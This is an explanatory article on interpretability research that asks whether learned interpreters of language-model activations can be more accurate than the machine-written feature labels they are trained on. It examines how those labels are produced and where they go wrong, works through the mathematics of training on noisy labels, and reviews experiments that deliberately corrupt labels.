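# Can a learned interpreter be more accurate than the automatic labels it was trained on?

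## What a learned interpreter is and what exceeding its labels would mean

A learned interpreter is a language model, or a small trained addition to one, that takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model (the subject model) and describes it in words. Researchers build an interpreter by collecting vectors from the subject model, pairing each with a short description (its label), and training the interpreter on the pairs. This takes tens of thousands of labels, so a language model usually writes them, and it gets some of them wrong.

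*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) both report interpreters that outscored the kind of machine-written labels they were trained on. This is surprising, because we would expect an interpreter trained on faulty labels to be about as faulty as they are. How much the result means depends on what the vectors are, what the training rewards, and which of several claims "outscored" refers to.

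### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces one list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Both groups worked on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

A single number in an activation seldom has a meaning of its own, and a whole activation usually mixes several meanings. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that behave like single units of meaning. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation as closely as possible by a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Li and colleagues used a set of about 131,000 directions for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times as many as there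 are numbers in the activation. Training doesn't label the directions; *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the labels are added later, by inspection.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and a sparse autoencoder had learned four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0, 1). On the token "Rhine" the activation is (2.6, 0.8, 0), which the autoencoder rewrites as 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. On "Nile" the activation is (2, 0.6, 0.8), or 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the third. On "Berlin" it is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the second direction alone. Someone who examined many texts this way would conclude that (1, 0, 0) is active on the names of rivers, with a strength of 2 on "Rhine" and zero on "Berlin".

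Nobody reads the texts for 131,000 features per layer, so the labelling is automated. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023, in which a language model looks at the passages where a unit is most active and writes a short explanation of what they share. Suppose the strongest passages for (1, 0, 0) all happened to come from a travel guide to Germany and mentioned the Rhine, the Elbe and the Main. The labelling model would then write "German place names" as the feature's automatic label, which would be wrong.

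### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model normally takes text as input, but it first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. An experimenter can therefore give the model a vector such as (1, 0, 0) by writing a prompt with a meaningless placeholder and replacing the placeholder's embedding with that vector.

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) use a model's ability to repeat or summarise a passage without special training. Their prompt is a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". They run the model on this prompt, replace the vector at the placeholder's position in an early layer with the vector to be described, and take the text the model then writes as the description. In most of their experiments, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they used five placeholders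 in a row and made the swap at layer 3.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) set out the general scheme at about the same time. The experimenter takes the vector h at some layer and position of a source prompt, applies a mapping f to it (which may leave it unchanged), and replaces the vector at a chosen layer and position of a target prompt with f(h). The target prompt can run in the same model or a different one, and its wording determines what the experimenter learns. "The capital of X is" tests whether a country's capital can be read from its vector, and "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has worked out who or what a name refers to. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", vectors from successive layers yielded descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander.

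Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the swap can add information that the vector did not contain. Chen and colleagues give the example of the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may contain all of that, or it may contain only "Mount Everest", with the later layers adding the rest because sentences about Everest often continue that way. To distinguish these cases, Chen and colleagues compare the probability of each word with and without the vector.

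Without training, the procedure is also unreliable. Pepper and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that the result depends heavily on how the experimenter scales the vector's length. Most vectors give accurate descriptions only within a narrow range of scales. Outside that range, the model writes equally fluent sentences that are unrelated to the vector, so a reader cannot detect the failure from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a more obvious failure in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their model had never been given a vector from its own middle layers in place of a word, and before training it produced nonsense.

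### What the training rewards

The standard remedy is to show the interpreter many vectors together with their labels. Write v₁, …, v_N for the vectors and y₁, …, y_N for the labels. Training adjusts the interpreter's parameters so as to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | vᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | vᵢ) is the probability that the interpreter, with vᵢ injected into its prompt, writes exactly the label yᵢ. A label is several tokens long, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both use this objective, apart from details such as how they average over tokens.

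The formula contains only vectors and labels, not the texts on which a feature is active, so it has no term for whether a label is true. Suppose the training set includes the river feature with its wrong label, "German place names". An interpreter that strongly favours "names of rivers" and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on this pair (in natural logarithms). One that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.5. Training moves the first interpreter towards the second. An interpreter that minimised the loss on the training set would reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones.

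Any room for improvement comes from two other sources. The interpreter uses one set of parameters for thousands of pairs, which makes it hard to memorise each mistake separately, and the label of a feature held out of training is not part of the training loss. Pepper and colleagues compare the interpreter to a regression line, which can lie closer to the truth than the noisy points it is fitted to.

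Researchers train interpreters in four main ways, and they rely on labels to different degrees:

- A small adapter: Pepper and colleagues freeze the language model and train only a transformation of the vector before it goes into the prompt, in its simplest useful form f(v) = αv + b, which has 4,097 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.
- A fine-tuned explainer: Li and colleagues adjust the weights of a copy of the subject model, or of some other language model, until it produces the labels.
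- A question-answering oracle: Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a model on about a million examples to answer questions about the vectors in its prompt.
- Training by reconstruction: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have one model turn an activation h into a text and a second model turn the text back into a vector ĥ, and they train the pair to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

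The last two partly escape the problem of faulty labels. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training mix for oracles combines conversational questions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after the activations the oracle receives. In the prediction task, the right answer is the text itself, so no labeller can have got it wrong. Reconstruction uses no labels in its main phase, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude, whose style persists to the end of training. Reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the interpreter's text is true, since the objective rewards any text from which the second model can recover the vector.

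### Three claims that share a word

Saying that an interpreter goes beyond its labels may mean that, for a feature kept out of training, its description is more accurate than the feature's own label. For example, an interpreter trained without the pair (1, 0, 0) and "German place names" might receive (1, 0, 0) and write "names of rivers", a more accurate description. Of the three claims, only this one addresses whether an interpreter can be more accurate than its labels. Testing it requires a held-out feature, its existing label, and a measure of accuracy that does not depend on that label. The claim is normally about averages, so an interpreter can be more accurate on average over thousands of features and still do worse than the label on many of them.

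A weaker claim is that the interpreter works on new vectors of the kind it was trained on. Li and colleagues held out 1,550 sparse-autoencoder features, 50 from each layer, and compared their explainer with a lookup that finds the most similar training feature and returns its label. An interpreter that beats the lookup has learned something about how directions relate to meanings, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the labels. If the labelling model regularly mistakes the setting of a passage for its subject, as it did with the travel guide, an interpreter that generalises well may still learn to make the same mistake on new features.

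The most ambitious-sounding claim is that an interpreter can handle kinds of vector or question it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues trained explainers on features, then tried them on whole activations and on the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues fault earlier work for testing narrowly trained models only on things like held-out features. They asked their oracles to name a secret word that a fine-tuned model had learned to hint at but never say, although the oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models. This ability matters a great deal for auditing models, but it has little bearing on label quality, because there is usually no automatic label to beat for a whole activation or a hidden word. An interpreter could also improve on every label in a feature dictionary and still be useless on whole activations.

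### Why agreement with the labels cannot settle the matter

The easiest way to grade an interpreter is to compare its descriptions with the labels of held-out features. Li and colleagues do this with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge. They ask it whether a description accurately describes when the feature activates, but give it only the description and the label, with none of the texts. A label compared with itself gets full marks by definition, so an interpreter can at best tie with the labels on this measure, and it is certain to tie if it copies them.

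The river feature from the earlier example is active on the first two of six short texts, which mention, in order, the Rhine, the Nile, Berlin, Munich, a violin and a bicycle. The table shows how three descriptions of the feature would fare on these texts.

| Description | Agreement with the label | Texts sorted correctly, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| "German place names" (the label) | full marks | 3 |
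| "places in Germany" (an interpreter that repeats the error) | nearly full marks | 3 |
| "names of rivers" (an interpreter that is right) | low | 6 |

Over a whole set of features the distortion can be large. Suppose 30 labels in 100 are wrong, and the judge gives one point for a match and none for a mismatch. A flawless interpreter scores 70. An interpreter that reproduces every label scores 100, and it loses a point for each wrong label it corrects. An interpreter that repeats all 30 mistakes and adds 30 of its own also scores 70. Agreement can still reveal a bad interpreter, such as one that scores 10 against mostly correct labels, but it can't show whether a good interpreter is more accurate than the labels.

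This happens with real features too. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. One was for a feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but whose label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer's description, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", fits the feature but still scored zero. Li and colleagues also used each description to predict where its feature would be active, and correlated the predictions with the real activations. On this measure, the explainer trained from the subject model itself scored higher than the labels. They attributed this to noise in the labels.

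## How automatic labels are made and where they go wrong

An interpreter's chance of improving on noisy labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors vary from label to label and cannot be predicted from the vector. The river feature's label, "German place names", was a random error, since a similar feature for lakes would probably not have drawn its strongest passages from the same travel guide. Systematic errors are ones that the labelling procedure repeats across similar features. If the labelling model named the country whenever it was given passages about geography, the features for rivers, lakes and mountains would all get the same kind of wrong label, and an interpreter could learn to produce such labels too.

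### The standard pipeline

The method of summarising the passages that activate a unit most strongly goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons (single units in the model's layers) of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from its label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

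Later groups kept this scheme and changed its parts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for sparse-autoencoder features, and first released the work in 2024. Its steps are typical:

1. Run the subject model over a corpus and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus.
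2. For each feature, choose some of the passages on which it is active. They chose 40, each 32 tokens long.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they share. They used Llama 3.1 70B.
4. Test the label on other passages. Some groups write several candidate labels at step 3 and keep the one that scores best here.

Choi and colleagues (2024) used the variant with several candidates to label the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Their labelling model was GPT-4o-mini, according to Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

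In 2026 many researchers take their labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features with labels from several versions of this pipeline. Some groups have replaced the single pass with an agent, a language model that proposes a label, writes sentences to test it and revises it. The agent in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, 50,000 training labels would take about 38 billion tokens, so the simpler pipeline remains the practical way to produce that many.

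### Errors from the choice of passages

A label can only reflect what the corpus contains. In a set of 131,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30 percent of a layer's features were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15 percent were never active. A label based on few passages has more random error. If the corpus lacks a type of text, such as court judgments, the error is systematic, because every feature for legal language is labeled using only the legal language found in other kinds of text. Short passages also have a systematic effect. Paulo and colleagues expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that respond to longer stretches of text.

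Many pipelines then show the labelling model only the passages on which the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues compared this with choosing active passages at random or evenly from ten bands of activation strength. They tested labels for more than 500 features, using 100 active passages (ten from each band) and 100 inactive ones for each feature. Labels written from the most active passages were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones, and scored lower overall.

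The table gives two of their examples, with shortened labels. The detection score here is the share of passages that a judge, given only the label, correctly sorts into active and inactive, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Feature | Label from the strongest passages | Detection | Label from the whole range | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buff" | a buffer, as something that separates, shields or protects | 0.74 | words for separation (buffers, zones, cushions), or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
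| food | food or events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.54 |

The first feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" as well as to the idea of a buffer, but the strongest passages contained only the idea. For the food feature, the wider choice of passages made the label worse, because the weaker passages obscured the pattern and the labelling model described grammar instead. Sampling from the whole range improves labels on average but makes some much worse.

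Showing only the strongest passages narrows every label the procedure produces. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found a related problem in image models. A feature for weakly stained tissue could be most active on empty microscope slides, which are as weakly stained as possible but are poor examples of the concept. On tissue images, labels written from the most extreme examples scored 63.6 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 69.9 percent for labels written from images above the 40th percentile of activity. On satellite images, the best threshold was the 50th percentile, and the gap was about as large. On computer-generated faces, where such outliers are rare, higher thresholds helped.

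A labelling model that sees only active passages also has no evidence of when the feature is inactive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every active passage but is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". This problem has been known since the method began. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. This error is systematic as well. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, adding randomly chosen inactive images to the prompt raised Meissen and colleagues' scores on all three of their image sets, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points.

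Researchers can easily miss this kind of error because a common human check misses it too. Raters look at the inputs on which a unit is most active and decide whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of active inputs that the label covers. A label such as "English text" would pass the check for most units.

### Errors from writing the label

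Even with well-chosen passages, the labelling model may pick out the wrong thing they share, as in the travel guide example. Meissen and colleagues describe the same risk in images, where those that activate a feature often share several attributes. They tried to separate the attributes by generating pairs of images that differed only in the concept. On faces this did slightly better than using random inactive images (67.2 against 65.9 percent), since software can add or remove glasses without changing the rest of the face. On tissue and satellite images it did worse, because there is no obvious way to remove "open water" from a picture of a lake.

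These errors are mostly random, because the unrelated trait that ends up in the label depends on which passages happened to rank highest. They become systematic when the trait and the concept usually appear together in the corpus. If nearly all the passages about rivers, lakes and mountains came from travel guides, the features for all three might get labels about tourism.

Most pipelines generate only one label per feature, which is another source of random error. Feldhus and Kopf note that the same prompt can yield different descriptions, and that the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording and the labelling model. A second attempt at the river feature might have produced "European rivers". But the prompt and model usually stay fixed for a whole set of labels, so any bias they introduce is systematic.

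The prompt that Paulo and colleagues published shows how such a bias can arise. They tell the model to write a concise description without listing possible interpretations, and they let it ignore uninformative examples. These instructions are reasonable for a feature with one meaning, but if a feature has two, the model has to name one of them or find a phrase vague enough to cover both. The model can still name both meanings, as it did in the second label for the "buff" feature, but the instructions apply to every feature and push every label the same way. The problem is worse for neurons. In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI warns that some neurons have behaviour too complex to describe briefly, because they represent either many concepts or one that people have no word for.

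Labels can also be too generic. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models often produce broad summaries that miss the particular concept. The label about prepositions and articles in the table is an example. A vague label is a safe answer when passages seem to have little in common, so the labelling model is likely to give one to many hard features. An interpreter could learn to do the same for any vector that resembles the vectors of those features. The tendency towards vague labels is therefore systematic, even though the exact wording may vary at random.

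Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote better labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, and both scored close to labels written by a human. They add that a prompt tuned for Claude might have widened the gap. Still, if people and two quite different models do about equally well with the same passages, much of the remaining error probably comes from the passages and from limiting each label to a short phrase.

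### Errors from picking the best candidate

Writing several labels for a feature and keeping the one that scores best should reduce the role of luck, but it is expensive because scoring a label costs far more than writing one. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200. By their figures, detection scoring with 100 passages costs about $5,900 per million features, and the method of Bills and colleagues costs at least six times as much as that.

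Selection also passes over any error that the score cannot detect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work through an example. A neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The score of Bills and colleagues used ten passages, the five on which the neuron was most active and five at random. The label loses nothing on the first five, and it loses something on the others only if one of them contains "2001". If a fraction p of the corpus contains "2001", the probability of that is

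1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the error would show up in about one test in 200. In the other 199, the faulty label would score the same as "the year 2000". Choosing among candidate labels by this score reduces random error but barely reduces the systematic tendency of labels to be too broad.

### Effects on the output

The standard pipeline labels a feature by the text that activates it and leaves out how the feature changes what the model writes next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Later layers might use its activity to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and the activating passages would look the same in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its label had a detection score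 of only 0.6.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a feature by both its inputs and its outputs, and Liu and colleagues built on their work. For each of 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues' agent wrote one description of the text that activates the feature and another of the words that become more likely when an experimenter strengthens it. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features. The two descriptions expressed the same concept in 29.3 percent of these features and different but related concepts in 63.7 percent. The researchers could not establish a connection in the remaining 7 percent. One feature responds to "progress" and makes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" more likely.

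The total of 70.7 percent depends on a strict definition of when two concepts are the same. A feature that Neuronpedia labels "Trucks and related vehicles" counts as having different concepts because it promotes "load", "freight" and "sleeper", though many readers would accept "trucks" as a fair description of both what it responds to and what it promotes. The label "Isolation and individualism" has a clearer omission, because its feature responds to "alone" but promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". A language model helped sort the features into the three groups, and the authors reviewed its decisions.

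A label that leaves out a feature's effect on the model's output can still correctly describe the text that activates the feature, but it misleads readers who take it as a description of what the feature does in the model. The pipeline makes this omission for every feature, so training on its labels doesn't teach an interpreter to describe effects on the output, even if the vector contains that information.

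### Feature 62551

Several of these problems show up in one feature of Gemma 3 27B, number 62551 in a set of about 262,000 for layer 41. It was one of 40 chosen at random for a small experiment reported in a 2026 forum post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each feature's label from the five passages where the feature was most active. For number 62551, it wrote that the feature responds to parts of the word "Redbubble", or to common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, an online marketplace for printed goods.

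The three strongest passages do mention Redbubble. The fourth appears to come from a honey shop's FAQ page, the seventh is a release note about a software fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. Claude wrote an alternative label, "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns", from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations in the top passages. This label fits the honey shop passage but not the release note or the article about Veerappan. Redbubble may be an incidental trait of the top passages, or one of the feature's several meanings. It's also possible no short phrase describes this feature.

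The experiment tested each label on the passages ranked 6 to 15, mixed with passages that activate other features. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to pick out the passages that matched the label. It did little better than chance with the conventional labels and with two kinds of label based on the autoencoder's descriptions. The author concluded that either the labelling methods or the tests were "somewhat broken". The author also came to think the division into ranks 1–5 and 6–15 was inadequate, since labels written from the strongest passages are known to fit weaker ones badly.

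That probably explains only part of the result. The two labels that Paulo and colleagues wrote from the strongest passages scored 0.74 and 0.89 in the table above, when tested on passages from every band of strength. But those labels were written from 40 passages, while the forum experiment used five and its method usually uses 20. A fault in the test would also explain why all three kinds of label failed together. The case of feature 62551 is convincing because anyone can read the passages, but the near-chance average over 40 features is weak evidence about automatic labels in general.

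### How often labels are wrong

The most careful audit, by Huang and colleagues, examined the original GPT-4 labels. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, but more than a thousand neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The team randomly sampled 300 neurons from this best-scoring group, which made up about 0.6 percent of the total. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. They then checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid.

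The neurons were active on 64 percent of the sentences that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the sentences on which the neurons were active. In the test sentences, one neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 labels, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), though a weak correlation is less surprising when all the original scores lie between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between inputs and found no evidence that the model's answers changed as the labels implied.

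These are poor results for the best labels in the set, but neurons are harder to describe than sparse-autoencoder features, for which Paulo and colleagues found clearly higher scores. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, the median label had a detection score of 0.74, against 0.51 for labels assigned at random. A quarter of the labels scored 0.63 or less. With a typical label, then, the judge misclassifies about one passage in four, and a substantial minority of labels are not much better than guesses. Some of those mistakes are the judge's, and some features may have no good short label, so a low score doesn't prove that the labelling model missed a better description.

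In a small check of these scores for Paulo and colleagues, human raters compared 81 labels with about 700 passages and rated each match from 1 ("not related") to 4. Their ranking of the labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the detection score, which supports using the score to compare groups of labels but not to reject a particular label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a cheaper way to collect human ratings over all inputs, instead of only those that activate a neuron most strongly, and a statistical method for combining noisy ratings. They applied both to image models, so their results don't give an error rate for labels of language-model features.

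More recently, Liu and colleagues tested input descriptions on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. A language model used each description to write sentences that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. First drafts of the descriptions, based on Neuronpedia's example passages, scored 82.1 percent, and the agent's revisions raised this to 91.4 percent. The improvement suggests that ordinary labels contain errors that further testing can remove. The scores themselves are harder to compare with the other results because the test sentences are based on the description being tested. The test therefore leaves out text that activates the feature but is far from anything the description mentions.

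These measurements show that automatic labels have plenty of room for improvement, but they don't give a percentage of wrong labels. A label can be right about the strongest passages and wrong about the rest, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the label is for. The measurements also don't separate random from systematic error.

### Labels that do not come from a feature's passages

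Researchers also need labels for vectors other than sparse-autoencoder features, and they can make some of these vectors by choosing the label first. A researcher picks a topic such as "volcanoes", has a language model write passages about it, averages the subject model's activations over those passages and uses the topic as the label for the result. This removes the guesswork of summarising. However, synthetic passages tend to share a style, so the vector may also contain that style, which the label will always omit.

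Interpreters that answer questions need questions and answers to train on. A language model can write these from the text of the prompt that produced the activation. If a character in the prompt lives in Oslo, the pair might be "Where does she live?" and "Oslo". The answer is true of the prompt, but the activation at a later token may no longer contain it. When it doesn't, the interpreter learns to guess confidently, especially about the kinds of fact that the subject model regularly discards.

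A third source of labels is experiment. Besides feature descriptions, Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe the causal structure of a model's activations and the influence of particular input tokens on its output. To label a token's influence, a program can remove the token, run the subject model again and record whether the answer changes. No language model interprets the result, so the label is correct about that experiment by construction. It may still mislead someone who draws broader conclusions from it. If a prompt mentions Oslo twice and the program removes only one mention, the answer may stay the same, and the program will then record that the word has no influence even though the answer depends on it.

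## Which label errors training can remove

Training can remove label errors that vary between similar features, but it keeps the errors those features share, because the loss rewards an interpreter for predicting the labels whether or not they are true.

### What a perfectly trained interpreter would write

Consider a group of features whose vectors are so similar that the interpreter treats them alike, such as several features for the names of rivers. Let q(y | v) be the share of the group that carries the label y, and p(y | v) the probability that the interpreter gives to y. The average loss over the group is

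−Σ q(y | v) log p(y | v) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where the sum runs over all the labels. H(q) measures how varied the labels are, and training the interpreter cannot change it. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the interpreter's probabilities are from the labels' shares. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when p = q. If 55 percent of the group had the label "names of rivers", an interpreter with unlimited data and training would give that label a probability of 0.55.

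An interpreter that picked its description at random with these probabilities would be right exactly as often as the labels. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model cannot outperform the best of its labellers if it imitates their mixture perfectly and samples from what it has learned. This assumes that every labeller is equally likely to label any given input. To do better, the interpreter has to favour its most likely outputs. If it always writes the most likely label, it gives the most common label in the group.

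### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 55 percent of a group of similar features have the right label, and the other 45 percent have nine different wrong labels, at 5 percent each. If the interpreter gives the most common label, it is right every time, although nearly half of its training labels were wrong. The right label doesn't need a majority. The interpreter would still always be right if only 15 percent of the features had the right label and the rest had seventeen different wrong labels, at 5 percent each.

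Now suppose 30 percent have the right label, 50 percent share a generic one such as "technical terms", and the remaining 20 percent are split evenly among four other wrong labels. The interpreter writes "technical terms" every time, so it is never right, although 30 percent of the labels were. It also scores lower than the labels if the generic label gets partial credit, with detection scores of 0.9 for the right label, 0.6 for the generic one and 0.5 for the others. The labels then average 0.67 and the interpreter scores 0.60.

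Language models can also sample between these extremes. A sampling temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely outputs. The table shows how often the interpreter would be right.

| Labels in the group | Temperature 1 (same as the labels) | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% right, errors scattered | 55% | 93% | 100% |
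| 30% right, 50% share a generic label | 30% | 26% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, using only players rated below a chosen limit. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often sound. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions.

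The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games, at least in positions common enough to measure. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, players rated 1500 mostly share their remaining weaknesses, and a vote can't remove shared weaknesses.

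*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with simulated experts who each knew different things, and also found that several kinds of variety in the data helped. Most automatic labels come from one labelling model with one prompt, so they have little of this variety. Spreading the features over several labelling models and prompts would probably turn some systematic errors into random ones, even if each label were no better.

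### When the labels are sentences

A correct label can be worded in many ways, unlike a chess move, which has one notation. Suppose 60 percent of the river features have a correct label, split evenly among six wordings, and 15 percent have the generic label "geographic terms", always worded that way. The rest have various wrong labels. The most likely complete label is then "geographic terms", because each correct wording appears only 10 percent of the time.

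In practice an interpreter writes one token at a time, which may help or hurt accuracy. If most of the correct wordings begin with "rivers", the interpreter writes that word first and continues from there. If they all begin differently, it starts with the generic "geographic" instead, because generic phrases vary less than precise ones.

However, the interpreter doesn't necessarily produce a generic label that is common in the whole training set, because only the label's share among similar vectors matters. In one of the sets Pepper and colleagues used, 51 features had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". One of them, held out of training, is active on code that handles events such as mouse clicks. When a language model wrote texts to match the label, only 2 percent activated the feature. The trained adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function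 definitions in code", and every text written from that description activated it. Features with similar vectors probably had more specific labels. The researchers call this example cherry-picked, though not unique, and the underlying language model may have recognised the feature without much help from the labels.

The derivation also explains why an interpreter learns to guess when its labels state facts that the vectors have lost, such as the city where a character lives. Similar vectors are then paired with labels that name the full range of cities, so the most likely answer is always the most common city in the training set. The interpreter's probabilities would be spread over many cities, but a reader who sees only one fluent answer can't tell that it is a guess.

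*Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that this happened with the question-answering data used to train the original oracles, because the answers were often hard to retrieve from the activations. For the replacement, the researchers had a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the first. Replacing only this dataset raised the oracles' chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310 over three training runs. That fits the explanation, although the new questions may also have been better in other ways.

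### How many labels each parameter needs

So far we have assumed unlimited training data. When the number of labels is limited, the interpreter's gain in accuracy over its labels depends on how easily it can memorise individual labels. For linear regression, we can calculate this effect exactly.

Suppose the true values are a linear function of the inputs with p parameters, and each of the n labels is the true value plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². A least-squares fit projects the n errors onto a space of p dimensions, so on average it keeps a fraction p/n of their variance. The average squared error of the fitted values is therefore σ²p/n, compared with σ² for the labels. With p = 1, this is the rule that averaging n measurements divides the variance by n.

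As p approaches n, the fit passes closer to every noisy point. At p = n, it reproduces the labels and the gain is gone. On new inputs, which correspond to held-out features, the gain disappears at a smaller p. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected squared error on a new input is σ²p/(n − p − 1). The table gives both errors for 1,000 labels with σ² = 1.

| Parameters | Error on the training inputs | Error on new inputs |
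|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 9.09 |

With 500 parameters, the fit is no more accurate on new inputs than the labels would be. With 900, it is far worse.

More labels don't reduce an error that all the labels share. If every label is too high by c, a fit with a constant term is also too high by c. The labels then have an average squared error of σ² + c², and the fitted values have σ²p/n + c², which stays above c² however large n is.

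Pepper and colleagues' adapter that only rescales the vector and adds a learned constant vector has 4,097 parameters, and one of their sets has about 45,000 labelled features. The formula for new inputs would leave about a tenth of the random error with these numbers, but this isn't a forecast. Labels are sentences, which have no average, and "German place names" is not a fixed distance from "names of rivers". The adapter steers a frozen model with billions of other parameters, so the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to which functions the whole system can learn. Label errors also aren't independent. As in the formula, though, an interpreter with little room to memorise separate mistakes has to rely on patterns that many labels share. Pepper and colleagues' largest adapter, with 16.8 million parameters, did overfit its labels.

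### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test the voting argument by starting from correct labels and corrupting a known share of them. Most such experiments use image classifiers. *Who Said What* (2017) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01 percent of the test images. When the researchers changed each label to one of the nine wrong digits with a probability of 0.5, it misread 2.29 percent. With a probability of 0.8, it misread 8.23 percent. They corrupted the labels only once, before training, so the network could not average over several labels for the same image and had to learn from other images of the same digit.

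Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went further and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels given to images of a particular digit, about 11 were correct and each wrong digit accounted for about 10. A network trained on these labels still classified 91 percent of the test images correctly.

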